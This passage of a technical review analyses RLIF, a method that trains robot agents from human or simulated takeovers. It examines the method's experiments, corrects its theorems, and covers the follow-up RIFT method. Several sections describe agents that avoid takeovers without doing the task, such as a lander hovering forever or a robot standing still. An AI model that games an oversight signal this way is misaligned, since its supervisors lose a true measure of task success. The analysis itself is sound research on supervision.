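Good judgement still doesn't fully explain how an expert that scored 15 on Hopper could train an agent that scored 108. The simulated supervisor compares the agent's action with the expert's action, not with the best possible one, so an agent that copied the bad expert exactly would always be within the tolerance. It would face only the unavoidable 5% of takeovers that happen by mistake. Luo and colleagues also assume in their theory that the expert's own policy does not provoke takeovers.

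The bad expert's policy therefore earns the highest possible takeover reward, and so does a policy that scores 108. Since the reward is the same for both, something else must have led the agent to the better one.

Exploration may partly explain how the agent can outperform the expert. The agent varies its actions while it learns, so if its usual action were barely acceptable, some of the variations would fall below the supervisor's threshold. It can reduce takeovers by choosing actions that are comfortably better than the expert's. This would raise the agent somewhat above the expert's level, but the incentive to improve weakens once there is a safe margin.

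The starting data are probably the larger influence. Before the first takeover, the replay buffer already contained 50 skilled runs on Hopper, and every action in them had a reward of 0, the highest available. An algorithm that trains on those runs repeatedly will tend to assign their actions high values, and the supervisor, whose Q-values also came from skilled behaviour, would seldom take over when the agent chose them. The agent therefore had skilled behaviour to learn from, even though the expert who took over was poor.

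This explanation is an inference from the set-up. The published ablations do not test it, because they vary the expert's skill and the supervisor's Q-values but not the demonstrations. One could test it by starting with demonstrations as poor as the expert, or with an empty buffer. If the Hopper agent still reached 108, most of its success would be due to the takeovers, whereas a score near 15 would point to the demonstrations.

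### Why random takeovers taught anything

With random takeovers, RLIF scored 104 on Hopper, while the expert scored 40. Random takeovers contain no information about which actions are bad, so the agent should have learned nothing if only the penalty mattered.

The likely reason is that a random penalty still depends on who chose an action, though not on how good the action is. The −1 always goes to one of the agent's own actions, while the expert's actions and the demonstrations always get 0. Luo and colleagues used three rates of random takeover. At the lowest, the agent acts alone for one to ten steps before the next takeover, or 5.5 on average, so about 18% of its actions (1 in 5.5) receive the penalty. The figure is 33% at the middle rate and 67% at the highest, where the agent gets only one or two steps at a time.

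In a hypothetical state, all 100 demonstrations contain action A. The agent has tried A and another action, B, 100 times each, and a random takeover followed 18% of its attempts at each.

| Action | Demonstrations, reward 0 | Agent's attempts | Penalties | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 18 | −0.09 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 18 | −0.18 |

The algorithm rates A above B only because some of the people or programs that chose A were exempt from the penalty, which amounts to indirect imitation. The preference weakens as the agent gathers more experience of its own. After 900 attempts at A, the average reward for A would be −0.162, only slightly better than for B.

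If random takeovers do lead to imitation, the agent should end up about as good as the expert it imitates, and on Walker2d it did. With random takeovers, experts that scored 110, 70 and 20 produced RLIF agents that scored 107, 76 and 19. HG-DAgger, which explicitly imitates the expert, scored 113, 70 and 20. RLIF therefore performed almost the same as imitation, although its middle score varied by 50 points between runs.

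The Hopper results look more like imitation of the demonstrations. Random takeovers scored 94, 104 and 75, so the score hardly depended on the expert, and even with the worst expert it was at least as good as the 65 from behavioural cloning. The difference between the tasks could come from Hopper's larger number of demonstrations (50 instead of 10) or its more frequent updates. But Pen also had 50 demonstrations, and RLIF with random takeovers scored only 43, 34 and 28 on it, below behavioural cloning each time. Exempting the demonstrations from the penalty evidently isn't always enough for the agent to learn from them.

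Luo and colleagues draw a different lesson from the random condition. Takeovers guided by Q-values worked better, especially with bad experts, so they conclude that the timing carries a useful signal about the task. The Walker2d results support this strongly. With the same demonstrations and the same expert, which scored 20, takeovers guided by Q-values led to a score of 103 and random ones to 19. Some of that difference may come from the amount of bad data instead of the signal. A random supervisor keeps adding poor expert actions at the same rate throughout training, while one that judges by Q-values intervenes less as the agent improves. But on Hopper with the 40% expert, good timing added only four points (108 versus 104), so the high score there is very weak evidence that the takeover signal helped.

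A stricter control would separate these influences. It could penalise randomly chosen agent actions without letting the expert act, or give the expert's actions the same average penalty as the agent's. The published experiments include neither control.

### Peg insertion and cloth unfolding

In the robot experiments, a human operator decided when to take over, and did so whenever the robot seemed to be doing badly. This avoids the most artificial part of the simulation. A seven-joint arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm and, in a second task, hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. It worked from the images of two wrist cameras.

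| Task | Training | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 6 rounds, about 20 minutes | 20 |
| Cloth unfolding | 7 rounds | 19 |

The 20 minutes include robot resets, computation and planned stops. Twenty minutes is fast for a robot that learns from camera images without a task reward.

These tests are also the best evidence that RLIF does not need expert demonstrations. The replay buffer started with five recordings that Luo and colleagues describe as suboptimal, rather than the skilled ones used in simulation. Five poor recordings still help considerably on a task that lasts at most five seconds, since they can show the robot roughly where to go. The person's corrections during training also went into the buffer, and some may have shown the peg going in.

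An attentive operator also prevents the robot from avoiding the penalty by doing nothing, because the operator takes over if it just hovers over the hole. The operator's judgment of bad performance reflects the goal of the task, as the simulated supervisor's Q-values did.

Luck may have contributed to these results, since a robot with a true success rate of 86% would succeed in all 20 trials about 5% of the time. A larger limitation is that both tasks are short and have immediately visible results, and an expert user supervised the robot. These conditions are close to the best case for judging a robot's actions by eye.

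### Tests without the demonstrations

Later researchers have used RLIF as a baseline, and two of their experiments happen to remove some of the support the original agents had.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, built a set of simulated robot tasks without demonstrations. Human operators decide when to take over, and a trained policy then supplies the corrective actions. On a cabinet-opening task, they compared the original RLIF with a version that also received 10 points for success and lost a point for a safety violation. The two did about equally well for the first 3,000 training steps. After that, the original version deteriorated rapidly, but the other did not.

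Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the missing task reward, since the robot was learning mainly to avoid takeovers and had nothing to guide it towards the open door. This fits the idea that the demonstrations provided that guidance in the 2023 experiments, but it isn't a clean test. Zhang's operators could take over at most five times in a 50-step episode. After the fifth takeover, the original version could receive no further penalty, while the other version could still earn the reward for success. The comparison also covers only one task.

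Pronovost and colleagues removed the corrective actions instead. Their supervisor could only stop the episode. It used the Q-values of an optimal policy to compare each action of a simulated lunar lander with the optimal one, so a bad expert could not lower the standard. The agent started from a policy cloned from demonstrations, but RLIF's reward did not encourage it to stay close to that policy. It landed successfully in 62% of tests. With the same stops and the same supervisor, a variant that was also rewarded for staying close to the starting policy succeeded in 99%.

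## What do the guarantees for imperfect interveners prove?

Luo and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits how far an RLIF agent can fall short of the best possible policy when its supervisor is imperfect. With a repaired proof, the theorem holds for a supervisor who compares the agent with the reference policy π_ref, but it fails for the supervisor in their simulations, who compares the agent with the expert policy π_exp. Even where it holds, the theorem does not explain how a poor expert could train a good agent.

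### The theorem

The theorem concerns a task that never ends and gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. No policy can then be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if the discount factor γ is 0.99. Write V(π) for the value of a policy π, averaged over the starting states. The suboptimality gap of π is the value of the best policy minus V(π). Let π̃ be any policy that earns the highest possible takeover reward. Theorem 6.3 of the RLIF paper then states

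gap of π̃ ≤ min(gap of π_ref, gap of π_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the tolerance, and ε is the larger of two disagreement rates. The first is how often, when π̃ is run, its action differs from the one π_exp would take, and the second is how often it differs from the one π_ref would take. Both rates discount later steps, as the value does.

Suppose the best policy is worth 90, π_ref 85 and π_exp 80. The gaps of π_ref and π_exp are then 5 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 and a disagreement rate of 0.5, the last term is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. The gap of π̃ is at most 10, so π̃ is worth at least 80.

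That is less than π_ref is worth already. The same is true in general, as one can see by rearranging the theorem:

V(π̃) ≥ max(V(π_ref), V(π_exp)) − δε / (1 − γ)

The last term is never negative, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement over the better of the two policies, though the agent may still improve on both. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), so δε is the share of that value that the agent may lose relative to the better policy. In the example, this share is 5%.

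### Adding up the cost of single actions

The simplest derivation of the theorem uses the performance difference lemma and differs from the published proof. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) credits the lemma to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002).

Suppose the agent chooses one action a in state s and π_ref acts from then on. Compared with letting π_ref act from the start, that single choice costs

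c(s, a) = V_ref(s) − Q_ref(s, a)

The cost is negative if the agent's action is better than the one π_ref would take. The lemma states that these costs, discounted and added up along a run of π̃, give the whole difference between the two policies:

V(π_ref) − V(π̃) = expected sum of γᵗ × c(sₜ, aₜ)

By the definition of a Q-value, V_ref(s₀) equals c(s₀, a₀) + r₀ + γV_ref(s₁) on average. We can expand V_ref(s₁) in the same way, and then repeat this for each later state. The discounted rewards add up to V(π̃), and the discounted c terms add up to the sum above. For example, with γ = 0.99, if c is 2 for the agent's first action and 1 for its second, and the agent then acts exactly like π_ref, its value is 2 + 0.99 × 1 = 2.99 lower than that of π_ref.

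Now consider a supervisor who objects whenever an action costs more than δ. The actions of π_ref cost nothing, so at least one policy never gives the supervisor a reason to object. Luo and colleagues assume that the supervisor follows this judgement more often than not (β > 0.5). A policy with the highest takeover reward must therefore avoid every action that costs more than δ, in all the states it reaches. Its actions cost nothing where it agrees with π_ref and at most δ where it does not. The discount factors add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

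V(π_ref) − V(π̃) ≤ δ × ε_ref / (1 − γ)

where ε_ref is the rate of disagreement with π_ref alone. Adding the gap of π_ref to both sides gives the first half of the theorem. If the supervisor also compares the agent's action with the expert's, using the expert's own Q-values, the same argument gives the second half.

This version is slightly stronger than the published one because each half has its own disagreement rate. An agent that copies π_ref exactly has an ε_ref of 0, so it loses nothing. Under the published theorem, every state where π_ref and π_exp differ would still count against it.

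### A floor without a ceiling

The published proof bounds the difference between V(π̃) and V(π_ref) in both directions, and does the same for π_exp. If that were right, the agent could not be much worse or much better than either policy. An expert that scores 15 could then train an agent that scores 108, as in the Hopper experiment, only if the tolerance were very large.

The upper limit does not follow, as a task with one state and two actions shows. The good action earns 1, the bad action earns 0, and γ is 0.9. Both π_ref and π_exp always take the bad action. The supervisor does not object to an agent that always takes the good action, since that action is better than the one π_ref and π_exp take. The agent's policy has a value of 10, and the other two have a value of 0. With a tolerance of 0.5, the published proof would limit the difference to 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, but the difference is 10.

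The mistaken step subtracts an average over the states π̃ visits from an average over the states π_ref visits. The takeover rule does not limit that difference, because it compares two actions in the same state. It also limits only how much worse the agent's action may be. The performance difference lemma avoids the first problem because it evaluates every term along a run of π̃, and the derivation above does not need a limit on how much better the agent's action may be. The theorem therefore still holds after the correction.

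An earlier analysis of a similar takeover rule proved only the lower limit. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, let a teacher policy take control when the student's action costs more than a threshold, according to the teacher's own Q-values. They use the same lemma to show that

teacher's value − value of teacher and student together ≤ (1 − b) × threshold / (1 − γ)

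where b is a weighted takeover rate. With a threshold of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a b of 0.05, the two together lose at most 9.5 compared with the teacher alone. In their experiments, Xue and colleagues kept the average takeover rate below 5%, so the factor 1 − b would make little difference.

They regard the missing upper limit as an advantage. For a different rule, under which the teacher takes over whenever the student acts differently, they prove both a lower and an upper limit. They give the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. If the teacher prefers to follow and takes over whenever the student starts to overtake, the car can never pass. A rule based on value lets the student overtake if that leads to a better result. However, their guarantee covers the teacher and student acting together during training, whereas the RLIF theorem covers the agent acting alone.

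### How poor an expert does the theorem cover?

Luo and colleagues' assumption that the expert's own policy would not provoke takeovers sounds harmless, since people seldom object to what they would have done themselves. But if the supervisor judges actions against π_ref, it means that no action of the expert may cost more than δ. Applying the lemma to the expert gives

V(π_ref) − V(π_exp) ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

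In the first example, with π_ref worth 85 and a tolerance of 0.1, the expert must be worth at least 75, so the theorem does not cover an expert worth 40.

A higher tolerance would allow a worse expert but weaken the guarantee by the same amount. If π_ref has a value of 100 and the expert has a value of 15, the tolerance must be at least 0.85. An agent that disagrees with π_ref in every state could then fall 85 points below it, to the expert's value of 15.

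The theorem cannot guarantee more than the expert's own value, because it covers every policy that earns the highest takeover reward, and the expert's policy is one of them. A particular agent may have a better guarantee if its disagreement rate is low, but nobody can know that rate before training.

The bound from Wagener and colleagues is more flexible, because it lets the comparison policy trigger some takeovers.

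### The simulations use a different rule

The proof and the simulations also use different rules for when the supervisor takes over. In the simulations, the supervisor objects if the agent's action is worse than the expert's by more than δ, according to the reference Q-values. Luo and colleagues refer to this rule in the theorem's assumption, but in their proof the supervisor makes two other comparisons and objects if the agent fails either one. The first compares the agent's action with that of π_ref, using the reference Q-values. The second compares it with the expert's action, using the Q-values of the expert's policy.

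The one-state task shows why this matters. The discount factor is still 0.9 and the tolerance 0.5, but π_ref now always takes the good action and π_exp always takes the bad one. The reference policy has a value of 10, so the reference Q-values are 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for the good action and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the bad one. The expert's own Q-values are 1 for the good action and 0 for the bad one.

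| Comparison | Standard | Good action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations: expert's action, reference Q-values | 9 | 10, no objection | 9, no objection |
| Proof: reference action, reference Q-values | 10 | 10, no objection | 9, objection |
| Proof: expert's action, expert's Q-values | 0 | 1, no objection | 0, no objection |

Under the simulated rule, the supervisor doesn't object to either action, and occasional mistakes affect both equally. Every policy therefore earns the same takeover reward, including one that always takes the bad action. That policy is worth 0 and the best policy is worth 10, so the gap is 10. All the theorem's assumptions hold, since neither π_ref nor π_exp provokes an objection. The theorem as stated for this rule is therefore false, because it limits the gap to 0 + 0.5 × 1 / 0.1 = 5.

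Under the rule in the proof, the agent is penalized for the bad action and learns to take the good one. But the expert would then provoke a takeover at every step, which violates the theorem's assumption. Neither rule therefore gives a guarantee for an expert with good judgement but poor skill, the combination RLIF is meant to exploit.

A small change repairs the theorem. If the supervisor compares the agent only with π_ref, the derivation from the lemma needs no assumption about the expert at all:

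gap of π̃ ≤ gap of π_ref + δ × ε_ref / (1 − γ)

The expert can then be arbitrarily bad without weakening the guarantee, but must object to the agent's bad actions even when the expert would have done exactly the same. For example, a passenger who parks badly would have to notice when the car parks equally badly. People can sometimes do this, but it is harder than noticing that the car has done worse than they would.

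The lemma also shows what the simulated rule does guarantee. The agent's action may cost δ more than the expert's action in the same state, so the total loss compared with π_ref is at most

(δ + L) / (1 − γ)

where L is the average cost of the expert's action over the states that the agent visits. In the one-state task, L is 1 and the limit is 1.5 / 0.1 = 15. That is correct but useless, because no policy can lose more than 10. The worse the expert, the larger L tends to be, so this guarantee is weakest where RLIF's simulated results were most impressive.

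### A small tolerance at every step

Even the repaired guarantee requires a very small tolerance, because the agent can use up the whole tolerance at every step. A single step can earn at most 1, so with a tolerance of 1, an agent could give up the full reward at every step without drawing an objection and end up with nothing.

A tolerance of a few per cent of an action's Q-value can be just as lenient. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues allowed the Q-value of the agent's action to fall about 3% below that of the expert's. Suppose that π_ref earns 1 at every step, which gives it a value of 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, and that the expert's action also has a Q-value of 100. If the robot stands still for one step and π_ref would then take control, standing still has a Q-value of 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. The supervisor takes over only when the Q-value is below 97. The same comparison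 applies at every later step, so the robot can stand still forever, score 0, and cause no more takeovers than a perfect robot.

The calculation assumes that standing still does not leave the robot in a worse position, which may not be true of a robot that has to keep its balance. Where the assumption holds, the supervisor would have to object to a shortfall of less than 1% to get the robot moving. The simulated robots did learn to walk and hop, perhaps with the help of skilled demonstrations.

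Pronovost and colleagues use an optimal policy as both expert and reference in their lunar-lander experiments. This removes the conflict between the two rules, but the guarantee is still loose. They set tolerances of 5, 3 and 1 for takeovers of low, medium and high informativeness. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always disagrees with the optimal policy could lose up to 500, 300 or 100 points of discounted reward. A landing counts as successful if the undiscounted episode reward is at least 200. So even under the strictest of these supervisors, a landing could fail without contradicting the theorem.

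A larger tolerance also enlarges the set of policies that the supervisor never objects to. A lemma in the appendix of the RLIF paper states the reverse, that the set shrinks as the tolerance grows. The lemma's proof has the correct direction, because a policy that satisfies a strict supervisor also satisfies a lenient one.

### Can the worst case happen?

To show that the bound is tight, meaning that some case reaches it exactly, Luo and colleagues use the same one-state task with policies that choose at random. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities that π_ref, π_exp and the learned policy take the good action, with x₁ at least as large as x₂. Each policy's value is its probability divided by 1 − γ. The supervisor accepts the learned policy if x₃ is at least x₁ − δ.

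The paper sets x₃ = x₁ + δ, but the sign should be negative. The plus sign makes the learned policy better than π_ref, so it cannot be the worst case. With x₁ = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the learned policy would always take the good action and have a gap of 0, while the paper's formula gives 4. With x₃ = x₁ − δ = 0.6, the learned policy is worth 6 out of a possible 10, so its gap is 4. The disagreement rate ε is 1 because the two policies differ in the only state, so δε / (1 − γ) = 0.2 × 1 / 0.1 = 2. Adding the gap of π_ref, which is also 2, gives 4, so the bound is exact.

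The corrected example oddly requires the supervisor to judge the agent's probabilities, because a single bad action reduces the reward by 1, far more than the tolerance of 0.2. An example without random choice, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0.8, avoids this. If π_ref always takes the first action and the agent always takes the second, the agent loses 0.2 at every step, or 2 in total, which again equals the bound.

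Luo and colleagues are right that their bound is tight, although their example does not show it. No better guarantee is possible from the same information, because an agent that uses up its whole tolerance at every step earns the same takeover reward as one that acts perfectly. Training on that reward therefore does not favour the better behaviour.

### The comparison with DAgger

Luo and colleagues derive a corollary for DAgger, the method that copies the expert's corrections, by treating the expert as its own reference policy:

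gap of π̃ ≤ gap of π_exp + δ × ε_exp / (1 − γ)

where ε_exp is the rate of disagreement with the expert. They conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, because the theorem takes the smaller of two gaps while the corollary has only the expert's.

This does not follow, because the corollary is not about DAgger. Its π̃ is still a policy that maximises the takeover reward, whereas DAgger trains a policy to imitate the expert and never uses that reward. Even if the corollary did apply to DAgger, comparing upper limits would not show which method is better, because a gap of at most 10 may still be smaller than a gap of at most 5.

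The limit for RLIF isn't always lower, either, because the theorem uses the larger of the two disagreement rates. Suppose π_ref and π_exp are equally good but act differently in every state, and the learned policy copies π_exp. The disagreement rate is then 0 in the corollary and 1 in the theorem, so the theorem gives the weaker guarantee. Giving each half of the theorem its own rate, as in the derivation from the lemma, removes this problem.

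The original DAgger guarantee from Ross and colleagues is a more useful comparison. It limits the extra loss over T steps to uTε, where u is the largest loss that one error can cause. Their proof replaces the expert with the agent one step at a time, and this argument is the performance difference lemma for a task of fixed length. This guarantee also gives only a lower limit on the agent's performance.

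The two methods control different parts of the product. DAgger keeps ε low by training the agent to agree with the expert, but it doesn't limit the loss from each remaining mistake, so u can be as large as the length of the task in the worst case. The takeover penalty limits the loss from each deviation to δ, but it doesn't encourage agreement, so ε may be close to 1. An imitator that errs in 1% of its states, and loses up to 5 points per error, loses at most 5 points over 100 steps. An agent that always disagrees with its reference policy needs a tolerance δ of 0.05 for the same guarantee when γ is 0.99. Which method has the better guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the agent can learn to imitate its supervisor and how small a mistake the supervisor can detect.

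### From an ideal learner to a real one

The theorem applies to a policy that earns the highest takeover reward exactly. How much data an agent needs to get close is the subject of a second result from Luo and colleagues. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they show that some algorithm can come within e of the highest takeover reward using

S × C / ((1 − γ)³ × e²)

recorded steps, where S is the number of states. The factor C measures how well the expert's behaviour covers that of the optimal policy. If the optimal policy takes some action in some state 2% of the time and the expert does so 0.1% of the time, C is at least 20. If the expert never does so, C is infinite and the result guarantees nothing. Halving the permitted error e quadruples the amount of data, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1,000.

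Luo and colleagues point out that this is no more data than is needed to solve the original task with its true reward. But e measures the shortfall in takeover reward, not in task performance. In the one-state task with the simulated rule, an agent that always takes the bad action has a shortfall of 0 without any data, yet it fails the task completely. More generally, an agent could reach the target just by copying the expert.

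If the supervisor compares the agent with π_ref, the lemma can convert an error in takeover reward into an error on the task. If the supervisor follows its own judgement 95% of the time, as in the simulations, an action that loses more than δ lowers the expected takeover reward by 0.9. An agent within 0.09 of the highest takeover reward can then take the equivalent of only 0.1 such actions, after discounting. If γ is 0.99, one such action could lose up to 100 points, so the agent could lose 10 points on the task beyond what the tolerance allows, about 111 times its error in takeover reward. Since the amount of data needed grows with the square of the accuracy, guaranteeing the same accuracy on the task by this argument would take about 12,000 times as much data.

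The proof of the data requirement also assumes that 95% of the data comes from the supervisor's side, but in the simulations, takeovers become rarer as the agent improves. If the supervisor's share fell to 5%, the formula would require 19 times as many recorded steps.

The theorem differs from the training procedure in other ways. In the theorem, the penalty falls on the action that the supervisor judged. In the pseudocode, it falls on the transition before that action, so a harmless action can be penalised because the agent proposes a bad one next. The theorem also uses a reward of 1 for each step without a takeover and 0 for each takeover, while the training procedure uses 0 and −1. Luo and colleagues note that the two versions differ only by a constant, which makes no difference in a task that never ends. In Hopper, however, a fall ends the episode, so the constant can change which policy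 is best.

Finally, the theorem's supervisor reacts only to the current state and action, whereas the people whom Teegavarapu and colleagues studied reacted to stalled progress.

In the main published reply to RLIF, Pronovost and colleagues question its assumptions, not its proof, objecting that its need for highly informative takeovers is unstated. Their criticism does not depend on the difference between the two takeover rules, which a reader finds only by checking the RLIF paper's definitions against its proof. It would apply equally to the repaired theorem, because a supervisor who compares every action in every state with a good reference policy, with a small tolerance, is already giving the agent highly informative takeovers.

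## When can an agent avoid takeovers and still fail the task?

Pronovost and colleagues give an example of an agent failing because takeovers are not informative enough. A simulated spacecraft has to land on the moon, and the supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF's reward learns to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never lands.

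Every stop in this example is justified, but a gentle landing and an endless hover earn the same takeover reward because neither triggers a stop. The paper uses geometry to describe which policies earn the same reward and how much they can differ on the task.

### Visitation frequencies

The geometry is based on how often a policy leads to each combination of state and action. The visitation frequency of action a in state s is

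d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in s and taking a at step t)

Later steps count for less, as they do in the value of a policy. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1.

Suppose a lander chooses once whether to land, hover or crash, and then stays in that state forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the step where it chooses has 0.1 of the total discounted weight and all later steps together have 0.9. If the lander lands in 50% of its runs, hovers in 30% and crashes in 20%, the discounted frequencies of the three states are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. If each step in the landed state gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives 0, the value of this policy is 0.45 / (1 − γ) = 4.5.

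The takeover frequency is also a weighted sum. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor stops action a in state s, then

takeover frequency = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

Suppose the supervisor stops every attempt to crash and nothing else. The lander chooses to crash with a visitation frequency of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so its takeover frequency is also 0.02.

### Why the tied policies form a face

In this example, every policy is a mixture of always landing, always hovering and always crashing. The policies' visitation frequencies form a triangle with those three policies at the corners. The takeover frequency is 0.1 at the crashing corner and falls steadily to 0 at the opposite edge, which runs from landing to hovering. All the policies on that edge are tied for the fewest takeovers.

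In larger tasks, the triangle becomes a polytope, a shape with flat sides that can have many dimensions. The takeover frequency still changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so it is lowest on one of the polytope's faces, which can be a corner, an edge, a flat side or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Similarly, a flat board lowered onto a cut diamond may touch a single point, an edge or a whole facet.

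The policies on this face avoid both the actions that the supervisor stops and harmless-looking actions that make a later stop inevitable, such as building up so much speed that the lander can no longer brake in time. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if at least one policy avoids all stops, the face contains exactly the policies that never take either kind of action. Avoiding takeovers therefore removes these actions from the task but doesn't determine which of the remaining actions the agent should take.

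### Informativeness and the condition for success

How informative a supervisor is depends on how much the policies on the face differ in true reward. The measure is the largest difference between any two of them:

spread = largest value of Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) × r(s, a)

Here d and d′ are the visitation frequencies of two policies on the face, and r is the true task reward, which the agent never sees. In the example, always landing and always hovering differ by 0.9 in reward per step, or by 9 in value. This is the largest difference possible between any two policies in the task, so the supervisor gives no useful guidance on whether to land or hover. If the supervisor also stopped the agent from hovering, only landing would remain and the spread would be 0.

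When the spread is small, all policies with the fewest takeovers perform about equally well. Avoiding takeovers then guarantees success only if at least one of those policies is good. If a supervisor stopped the lander from both crashing and landing, for example, the lander could only hover. The spread would be 0, but the lander would still fail. The supervisors that Pronovost and colleagues simulate by comparing Q-values never object to the optimal policy's actions, so they cannot make this mistake.

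This condition is hard to check. Calculating the spread requires the true reward, and an engineer who knew that reward could train the agent on it directly. Counting takeovers does not help, since the count is zero for both the perfect lander and the hovering one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise cautions that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase.

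### No rule for breaking the tie suits every task

An algorithm still has to pick one of the tied policies. Pronovost and colleagues show that no rule for choosing works well on every task. For example, one spacecraft might have to land while another has to hover and take photographs. If both supervisors stop only crashes, the two agents receive identical feedback. A rule that chooses to land with probability p succeeds with probability p on the first task and 1 − p on the second, so it succeeds at most half the time on at least one of them. Doing better requires other information, such as a task reward or demonstrations.

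When several policies have the same takeover reward, RLIF favours the more random ones because its algorithm also gives a bonus for varied actions. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as the weight of the bonus approaches zero, the ideal solution is the most random of these policies. An agent would learn the same policy in the smaller task if the bonus were its only reward.

With only one choice, the most random policy lands half the time and hovers half the time. With repeated choices, the bonus can discourage landing. Suppose the lander has four equally safe actions at each step while it hovers, but no choices after it lands. Choosing at random among the four earns log 4, or about 1.4, times the bonus's weight at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever would earn a total of about 139 times that weight, while landing would earn almost no bonus. This may partly explain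 why the simulated lander stayed in the air.

The result applies to an ideal learner, whose final policy does not depend on where it started. A real learner may stay close to the behavior in its early experience for a long time, which fits the possibility that skilled demonstrations helped the simulated agents in the original RLIF experiments.

### Staying close to a prior policy

The remedy is to break the tie with a prior policy, π₀, which the agent has before the supervised training begins. The prior usually comes from behavioural cloning. It may be mediocre, as long as it contains some information about the task. Pronovost and colleagues call their method Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). The agent maximises

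expected Σ γᵗ × [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω × D(sₜ)]

where D(s) measures how far the agent's policy π departs from the prior in state s, and ω sets how much that matters. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(s) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

where π(a) and π₀(a) are the probabilities of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. The divergence is 0 when the two policies agree, and it becomes very large if the agent often takes actions that the prior almost never takes.

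Suppose the prior lands in 60% of runs, hovers in 10% and crashes in 30%. In the single-choice example, the best RIFT policy multiplies each of these probabilities by e^(−φ/ω), then rescales them to sum to 1. A randomness bonus of the same weight has the same effect as a prior that chooses all three outcomes equally often.

| Weight ω | RIFT: land / hover / crash | Randomness bonus: land / hover / crash |
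|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% / 14% / 0% | 50% / 50% / 0% |
| 1 | 74% / 12% / 14% | 42% / 42% / 16% |
| 100 | 60% / 10% / 30% | 33% / 33% / 33% |

With a low weight, RIFT removes the crashes and keeps the prior's six-to-one ratio of landing to hovering, but with a very high weight it hardly changes the prior. The randomness bonus favors neither landing nor hovering, and at the highest weight it makes crashes more common than under the prior.

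### What the guarantee covers

Pronovost and colleagues prove that the ideal RIFT policy is never taken over more often than its prior, and is taken over less often unless the prior was already at the minimum. The agent could always keep the prior, which has zero divergence, so any policy that scores better must make up for its divergence by reducing takeovers. With ω at 0.1 in the example, the best policy's divergence penalty is about 0.04, while the expected number of stops falls by 0.3. The proof does not work for RLIF's randomness bonus, because keeping the prior can mean giving up some of that bonus.

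The guarantee does not cover success on the task. Suppose a prior lands gently in 1% of runs, lands fast in 59% and hovers in 40%. If four in five of the fast landings succeed, the prior succeeds in about 48% of runs without a supervisor. A supervisor who stops every fast landing leaves only the gentle landings and the hovering. With a low ω, RIFT keeps those two in their original ratio of 1 to 40. Takeovers fall from 59% to 0%, as proved, but the lander succeeds in only 2.4% of runs and hovers in the rest.

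In the February version, Pronovost and colleagues also derive a condition for when a small penalty brings the agent's choices closer to an expert's:

Σ φ(s, a) × (d_agent(s, a) − d_expert(s, a)) > 0

The condition requires the stops to fall mainly on behaviour that is more common in the agent than in the expert. Suppose the agent spends 80% of its time hovering and the expert 10%. If the supervisor stops half of all hovering steps, the sum is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the penalty helps. If the supervisor stops only crashes, and neither the agent nor the expert ever crashes, the sum is 0 and the penalty has no further effect, however long training continues. The condition covers only a small change to the policy, so it does not guarantee that repeated updates will reach the expert's level.

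### Putting RIFT into practice

The training algorithm, residual Q-learning, treats the prior as if it were already optimal for some unknown reward and adds the penalty for stops to that reward. The designer never has to work out the unknown reward. The algorithm can reuse old data, and if the supervisor acts after a stop, the designer can also add those actions to the data without a penalty.

Pronovost and colleagues treat each stop as a cut-off with a penalty, so the learning target is −1 + γV(s′). When they treated stops as terminations and set the penalty to zero, the lander learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, although it should have kept its prior policy. They attribute this to the loss of all later rewards. But the objective itself would not produce this effect, because a policy that matches the prior has zero divergence and so no later reward to lose. The cause may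 therefore be how the neural-network version calculates its rewards.

The prior also had to be simplified. The standard algorithm limits each action to a range from −1 to 1 in a way that can make the extreme values too probable. In one test with a simulated running robot, this made performance collapse even without a penalty. Replacing the prior with a narrow bell curve around its usual action solved the problem. With the usual ω of 0.001, the penalty at each step is then 0.2 times the squared distance between the agent's action and the prior's. At a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent change of about 0.22 in one engine command adds up to the same penalty as one immediate stop. The agent can therefore make small lasting corrections with little penalty, but large ones must bring enough benefit to offset theirs.

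### Experiments with simulated supervisors

Pronovost and colleagues ran their experiments without human participants. For the main comparisons, they used one optimal policy to judge the agent's actions and to provide the demonstrations from which they cloned priors of varying quality. The lander trained for 2.5 million steps, with its policy fixed for the first 200,000 while it learned to estimate values. The researchers then tested each agent without a supervisor and separately counted how many episodes would have contained at least one stop.

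RIFT, the variant that reached 99% on the lander compared with RLIF's 62%, landed more reliably than RLIF at all three tolerances. Its advantage was greatest with the most lenient supervisor.

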